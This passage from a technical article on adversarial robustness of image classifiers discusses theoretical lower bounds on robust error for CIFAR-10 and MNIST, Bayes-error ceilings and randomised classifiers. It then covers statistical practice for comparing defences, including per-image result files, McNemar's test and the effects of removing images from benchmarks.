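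If images of different classes are always more than 2r apart, a classifier that gives each picture the class of the nearest known image is robust to any change of up to r, because the changed image is still within r of the original and more than r from every image of another class. A classifier with 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's test set therefore almost certainly exists, and conflicts between dataset images can't explain why all 17 models in the 2021 count failed on the same 2,471 test images.

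But the rule works only if the labelled images it compares against include the test images. An ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier has only the training images, so it has no such guarantee. Yang and colleagues found that, under attack, three robust training methods all did much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for two of them. They conclude that the shortfall comes from current training methods and that the data don't make it inevitable.

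Two of their datasets did contain unavoidable failures. SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, has one picture that appears twice with different labels, and a subset of ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates. A classifier must get one of two identical pictures wrong if their labels differ, even without an attack.

### Counting unavoidable failures

With only two classes, the minimum number of failures is easy to compute. By a theorem of graph theory, it equals the largest number of conflicting pairs that have no image in common. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, write this as a transport problem. Pair each image of one class with an image of the other, at a cost of 0 if the two are in conflict and 1 if they aren't. If C is the lowest possible average cost, then

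$$\text{minimum error}=\frac{1-C}{2}.$$

With 2,000 images in each class and at most 100 separate conflicting pairs, C is 0.95 and the minimum error is 2.5%, or 100 of the 4,000 images. Their theorem also covers continuous distributions. The minimum is over all possible classifiers, so no network design can achieve a lower error.

Bhagoji and colleagues computed this for classes 3 and 7 of each dataset, using 2,000 training images per class. In CIFAR-10, these classes are cats and horses. Under the maximum norm, CIFAR-10's minimum error was zero up to a budget of about 0.2, or 51/255. That is higher than the 27/255 for the full training set because fewer images and classes leave fewer chances for a close pair.

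With more than two classes, finding the exact minimum for fixed classifiers becomes impractical for large datasets. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, therefore bound it from both sides. For one side, they adapt a classical formula that guarantees a conflict-free set of at least

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{d_i+1}$$

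images, where d_i is the number of conflicts that image i has. For the five cats and dogs this gives 1/3 + 4 × 1/2 = 2.33, so at least three images, which is the true maximum. At small budgets, their two bounds nearly coincide on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The table combines their results with those of Bhagoji and colleagues and the budgets implied by the distances that Yang and colleagues measured.

| Training images compared | Budget type | Usual budget | Minimum error |
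|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all classes | Maximum norm | 8/255 | Zero below about 27/255 |
| CIFAR-10, cats and horses | Maximum norm | 8/255 | Zero up to about 51/255 |
| CIFAR-10, all classes | Euclidean | 0.5 | About zero at 2.0, above zero by 3.0 |
| MNIST, all classes | Maximum norm | 0.1 to 0.3 | Zero below about 0.37 |
| MNIST, digits 3 and 7 | Maximum norm | 0.1 to 0.3 | Zero until close to 0.5 |
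| MNIST, digits 1, 4 and 7 | Euclidean | About 1.5 | 0.45% at 2.0, 11% at 3.0 |

Dai and colleagues give the CIFAR-10 minimum at 2.0 as exactly zero. They say the same of MNIST, but their figure for three digits is 0.45%, so the zeros may be rounded. By 3.0, CIFAR-10 has about three million conflicts involving three images of different classes, so its minimum there cannot be zero.

Real defences fall far short of these limits. The best certified CIFAR-10 model that Dai and colleagues found could not be proved correct on 60% of images at a Euclidean budget of 1.0 and 80% at 2.0. They also trained a TRADES network to tell planes, birds and ships apart. At a budget where the minimum possible error was close to zero, the network failed under attack on about 60% of its training images, while random guessing would fail on 67%.

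Conflicts don't seem to hold training back, either. At a budget of 3, Dai and colleagues trained without the images that even an optimal classifier couldn't always get right. Error over the full training set was 64%, compared with 57% when they kept those images. Larger networks helped only at a budget of 1, the smallest in that comparison, whereas in Lee and Chung's counts, larger networks removed many of the shared failures at 8/255.

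### Conflicts with images outside the dataset

People can see a new class in an altered picture even at a budget where the minimum error is zero. In MNIST, the closest training images of two different digits are 0.737 apart, so none conflict at a budget of 0.3. Yet people saw a new digit in 21% of the pictures that Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm altered within that budget. Both results can hold because the conflict graph includes only images in the dataset. If someone alters a 3 until people read it as an 8, the new picture is not in the graph, so it adds no conflict.

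Adding such pictures would raise the minimum. If the altered versions of the 284 or so deceptive images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study were added to the CIFAR-10 test set, labelled as people see them, each would conflict with its original. Any classifier would then fail on at least 284 of the 10,284 images.

Adding ordinary images also raises the minimum error. For the digits 1, 4 and 7 at a Euclidean budget of 3.0, Dai and colleagues found a minimum of 8.8% with 1,000 training images per digit and 11.0% with the full training set, about six times as large. A minimum of zero for CIFAR-10's images therefore doesn't guarantee zero for every photograph that could have been in the dataset. Yang and colleagues accept this, but argue that images close enough to conflict must be rare, since they found none when they measured the test set.

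### Pictures with more than one possible label

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, tried to estimate the limit for all possible images. They start from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve without an attack:

$$\beta=E\big[\,1-\max_k p(k\mid x)\,\big].$$

Here p(k|x) is the probability that picture x belongs to class k. If a certain blurry picture shows a cat 90% of the time and a dog 10% of the time, even the best classifier will be wrong about it 10% of the time.

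Requiring robustness increases the overlap between classes, because each picture's label must also apply to the pictures around it. Zhang and Sun model this by blurring each class's distribution over the attacker's budget, and prove that the blurring never lowers the Bayes error. They then calculate an upper limit on robust accuracy, counting every picture too close to a class boundary as a failure.

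The method works well on an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, whose distribution is known exactly. At a budget of 0.15, blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. The ceiling was 85.72%, and a network trained for certification reached 84.24%.

For CIFAR-10 they give a ceiling of 67.49% at 2/255, compared with 62.84% for the best certified result they cite. This ceiling is almost certainly too low. It is meant to apply to every classifier, with or without certificates, but the RobustBench leader has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, a budget four times as large. The ceiling could hold only if attacks on that model had missed changes of 2/255 or less that cause misclassification on about 620 test images.

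The problem is probably that nobody knows the true distribution of CIFAR-10 pictures. Zhang and Sun estimated it by placing a small bump of probability around each known image and adding up the bumps. With 3,072 colour values per picture, the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on how wide the bumps are. No two training images of different classes are closer than 54/255, so the estimated overlap at 2/255 comes from the bumps and not from any conflict in the data.

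They answer the argument from separation by arguing that photographs lose information, so some pictures could show either of two classes. A dog photographed from behind may look just like a cat. They also point out that human annotators disagreed about the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. Some of that disagreement must be carelessness, however, and one mistaken answer is enough to put an image in that third. Such mistakes matter a great deal under the stricter of their two definitions of robustness, which counts a picture as an unavoidable failure if its label is uncertain at all.

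The limit is looser if a model has to withstand only most of the permitted changes. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) proves that the lowest possible error under this weaker requirement is at least the Bayes error for full robustness at a much smaller budget.

### Limits of the model and of learning

Some limits apply only to certain kinds of classifier. Suppose an attacker can turn any two of three images, a cat, a dog and a frog, into the same picture, but can't do this with all three at once. A classifier that always gives the same answer for the same picture can be robustly correct on only one of the three images, or 33%. A randomised classifier can do better, because each altered picture could have come from at most two of the originals. If it flips a coin between those two classes, it is right 50% of the time on each image.

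Dai and colleagues show that randomising gives no such advantage with two classes, and expect it to make little difference at small budgets. This triangle also can't occur under a maximum-norm budget, since three ranges of a colour value that overlap in pairs always have a value in common. Randomising can still help with a ring of five images, each in conflict with its two neighbours. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves a similar advantage against an attacker who is penalised for larger changes. In that setting, mixing a fixed classifier with a second one, chosen to counter attacks on the first, can lower the expected error.

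Even if a perfectly robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn from examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of artificial two-class tasks. Each input contains several values whose signs determine the label according to a fixed rule. The attacker's changes are too small to flip those signs, so a classifier that applied the rule would have 100% robust accuracy. The sign of another value directly indicates the label, and a simple classifier that uses it classifies every unattacked input correctly, but the attacker can flip that sign.

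The rule differs from task to task, and the training examples contain too little information about it. Averaged over the family of tasks, every learning algorithm has less than 51% robust accuracy, about the same as guessing. None of the inputs conflict, so this limit comes entirely from the lack of information in the examples. Two algorithms that are guessing may be right on different inputs, so the theorem doesn't imply that they fail on the same ones.

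## What to report and how to read it

Two short files, one for the models in the 2021 count and one for the RobustBench leader, would show how many of that count's 2,471 shared failures the leader withstands. Each file would list the test images and whether an attack succeeded on each one. Researchers already produce these results when they calculate robust accuracy, but they usually publish only the average.

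### Results image by image

The per-image results for all 98 models that Bunzel counted under CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would fit in about 120 kilobytes, at one bit each. Saving the altered images as well takes about 31 megabytes per model, and lets anyone confirm each failure and check that the attack stayed within the budget. Whether a defence succeeds on an image depends on which attacks were tried, so the file also needs the attacks, their settings and the date. For a defence that uses random noise, it should give the number of runs and how many classified the image correctly.

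Croce and colleagues describe a model whose developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and restarting one of its four attacks 30 times instead of once lowered it to 7.40%. On 10,000 images, the drop from 52.4% to 7.40% would turn 4,500 recorded successes into failures. AutoAttack now prints a warning if its gradient-free attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluation scores in general, proposes that every score come with a statement of its scope and a period of validity.

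RobustBench's standard record for a model has no field for results on single images. Croce and colleagues list fields such as the network design, the budget, whether training used extra data, and accuracy with and without an attack. Outsiders can rerun the attacks on downloadable models, but teams may keep their models private and still appear on the leaderboard. In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask for source code, the trained model and a one-line script that classifies an image, but not for a file of results. In *PRBench*, a newer benchmark, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare 229 models using summary measures such as accuracy, robustness and training time.

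Competitions between verifiers, the programs that search for proofs of robustness, come closer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) scores each program on individual instances, each made up of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. Programs report damaging inputs in a standard format, and the organisers check each input by running the network on it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) counted 437 results from one program that were wrong or lacked the required input. It also states a longer-term goal of requiring proofs when a program claims that no damaging input exists. The same kind of record would work for defences, although these competitions compare only verifiers.

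Researchers who test language models are building similar archives. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a shared format, with a companion file for results on individual questions when an evaluation includes them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such files should be the default, and presents a collection of 10.7 million responses from 444 models. It answers two objections: that releasing the files takes extra work, which shared formats and conversion software reduce, and that published test questions may end up in training data. CIFAR-10's images and labels are already public, but a list of the images that defeat every model could tempt teams to tune their defences to those images. Delaying the list's release or keeping some test images secret would limit this.

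### Describing the pool and the attack

A count of shared failures means little without a list of the models tested, giving each one's training method, network design, training data and any earlier model it was built on. RobustBench's record has no field for the earlier model. Two of its ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models are MeanSparse versions of others in the top ten, one based on the first-ranked model and the other apparently on the fourth, so the ten weren't all developed independently.

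A simple check is to leave out one family of models at a time and repeat the counts. If the all-fail set grows sharply without one family, only that family was robust on many of the contested images. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* similarly left out one developer's models at a time and found its question statistics fairly stable.

A comparison must use the same threat model for every model, and it should count an image as a success only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack tried. "Robust" can also refer to probabilistic robustness, the chance that a model is still right after a random change, which *PRBench* measures alongside adversarial robustness. A model can be right after 99.9% of random changes and still fail against an attacker who searches for the rest, so the two kinds of result should go in separate tables.

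An overlap figure should also come with the value expected by chance and a confidence interval. For models A and B in the 1,000-image example, shared failures are 24.0% (95% interval about 21.4% to 26.6%), compared with 9.6% expected if the models failed independently. The interval can come from the bootstrap Klein and colleagues used for kappa, as long as each resample keeps both models' results for an image together. Resampling each model separately would break the pairing and lower the overlap to about the chance value.

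Resampling doesn't work when the all-fail set is empty, because no redraw can contain a shared failure and the interval has zero width. The size of the test set still gives a rough limit. If 0.3% of all such images defeated every model, a random test set of 1,000 would include none of them about 5% of the time, so finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.3%.

### Whether one defence is really better

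Model A has 70% robust accuracy and model B has 68%, but the difference may be due to chance in which images were tested. Only the 80 images on which A alone succeeds and the 60 on which B alone succeeds help to decide, because the models have the same result on the other 860. If neither model were better, each of these 140 images would be equally likely to favour A or B.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, asks how often luck alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 80 to 60. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends it over comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets. If b and c are the two counts, the usual statistic is

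$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c},$$

where subtracting 1 allows for the fact that counts are whole numbers. Here it is 19²/140, or 2.58. Luck alone would give a value this high about 11% of the time, which is weak evidence that A is better. With few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly, as *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) does when there are fewer than 25.

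The same two accuracies could have come with very different evidence:

| Only A robust | Only B robust | Disagreements | Probability of a split this uneven by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.000002 |
| 50 | 30 | 80 | 0.03 |
| 80 | 60 | 140 | 0.11 |
| 320 | 300 | 620 | 0.45 |

*Two models with 700 and 680 successes on the same 1,000 images.*

Separate intervals for each model don't show this. A's interval is 67.2% to 72.8% and B's is 65.1% to 70.9%, and they overlap in every row, including the one where B never succeeds on an image that defeats A. *StyleAT* (2026), which tests defences for face recognition, found overlapping intervals throughout on only 156 pairs of pictures. Intervals for the differences between the defences would probably have been more informative. The difference between A and B is 2 points, plus or minus 2.3, and ignoring the pairing would widen the margin to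 4.1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this gain in precision "free" and recommends reporting paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores.

McNemar's test also shows that some leaderboard positions mean little. The RobustBench models at 71.07% and 70.69% are 38 images apart, a gap that would be significant at the 5% level only if the models disagreed on 356 or fewer of the 10,000 images. Lee and Chung's two snapshots of one network disagreed on about 1,350. At that rate of disagreement, a gap would have to reach about 0.74 points to be significant, and five of the nine gaps between neighbours in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 top ten are smaller.

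Comparisons on small test sets often miss real differences. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated a small improvement and found that McNemar's test detected it about 25% of the time with 500 examples and nearly 80% of the time with 2,000. If A really were two points better than B and they disagreed on 14% of images, we would need nearly 3,000 images for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

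A clear result can still mislead, because the test assumes that every recorded success is real. If a better attack broke B on ten of the 60 images that only B withstands, the split would change from 80 to 60 to 80 to 50, and the probability of a split that uneven arising by luck would fall from 11% to about 1%. Finding an overlooked weakness in A could just as easily erase A's apparent lead.

The test also compares two trained models, not the methods that produced them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about paired tests in general. Claiming that one training method is better requires several models from each method, trained with different random seeds.

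McNemar's test does not measure overlap either, and *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) warns against using it for that. If A alone succeeded on 300 images and B alone succeeded on another 300, the test would find no difference in accuracy, although they disagreed on 600 images.

Testing every pair in a large pool will also turn up some differences by chance. A pool of 17 models has 136 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about seven pairs could still appear significantly different at the 5% level. One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents software for testing robustness, does this for 21 comparisons and requires a probability below 0.24%.

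### Removing images from a benchmark

Dropping the 727 invalid images, as Bartoldson and colleagues propose, would stop the benchmark from rewarding models for reporting a class that people can no longer see. It would also make it easier to judge how much progress remains, because nobody should be aiming for 100% on the full test set. The leader is 26 points below 100% on the full set and 17 points below people on the filtered one.

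But the filter removed those images because of how an attack on one model, the leader, altered them. Suppose a rival is also robustly correct on 7,371 images, 200 of which are among the 727. The two models are tied on the full test set, yet the leader scores 79.49% after filtering and the rival 77.33%. The rival loses 200 successes, while any invalid pictures produced only by attacks on it stay in the test and count against it. Removing an image can also hide a real failure. One altered version of a frog may be unrecognisable while another, which also fools the model, still plainly shows a frog.

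Removing a pool's all-fail set causes more trouble. It multiplies the score of every model in the pool by the same number, so it adds nothing to the comparison between them. The best of the 17 models would rise from 63.92% to 84.9%. The current leader wasn't in that pool, and its 73.71% would become 97.9% if it withstands none of the 2,471 removed images, but only 65.1% if it withstands them all. Its filtered score would therefore be lower the more of the pool's unsolved images it had solved.

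Exam statistics can't identify the bad images in this group either. Test designers often look for bad questions by checking whether people who do well on the rest of the test also tend to get a given question right. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* used this check on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, and found questions that some otherwise strong models got wrong more often than weaker ones. But every model scores zero on an all-fail image, so there is no correlation to calculate, and someone has to inspect the image instead.

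Researchers should report both scores. The score on the full test set keeps results comparable over the years, and the filtered score better indicates what is attainable. The filtered score should come with a dated list of the removed images and the reason for each removal, based on altered images from attacks on several models. Researchers should keep testing new models on the removed images so that they notice any later successes.

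### Readings to reject

Even complete results for every image invite three mistakes.

- **Treating the union rate as achievable robustness.** The union rate leaves out the rule that a combined system needs, so it should appear next to the best single model's score and, if a combined system exists, that system's own score under attack.
- **Treating the all-fail set as a permanent limit.** New models can shrink the set and better attacks can enlarge it. Calling a failure unavoidable takes separate evidence, such as a conflict between two images.
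- **Treating contested images as proof that defences work differently.** Random seeds alone can produce them, so before attributing the 140 disagreements between A and B to their methods, researchers should train each method twice and count how often the copies disagree. If two copies of A differ on 130 images, the 140 is hardly evidence of different mechanisms.
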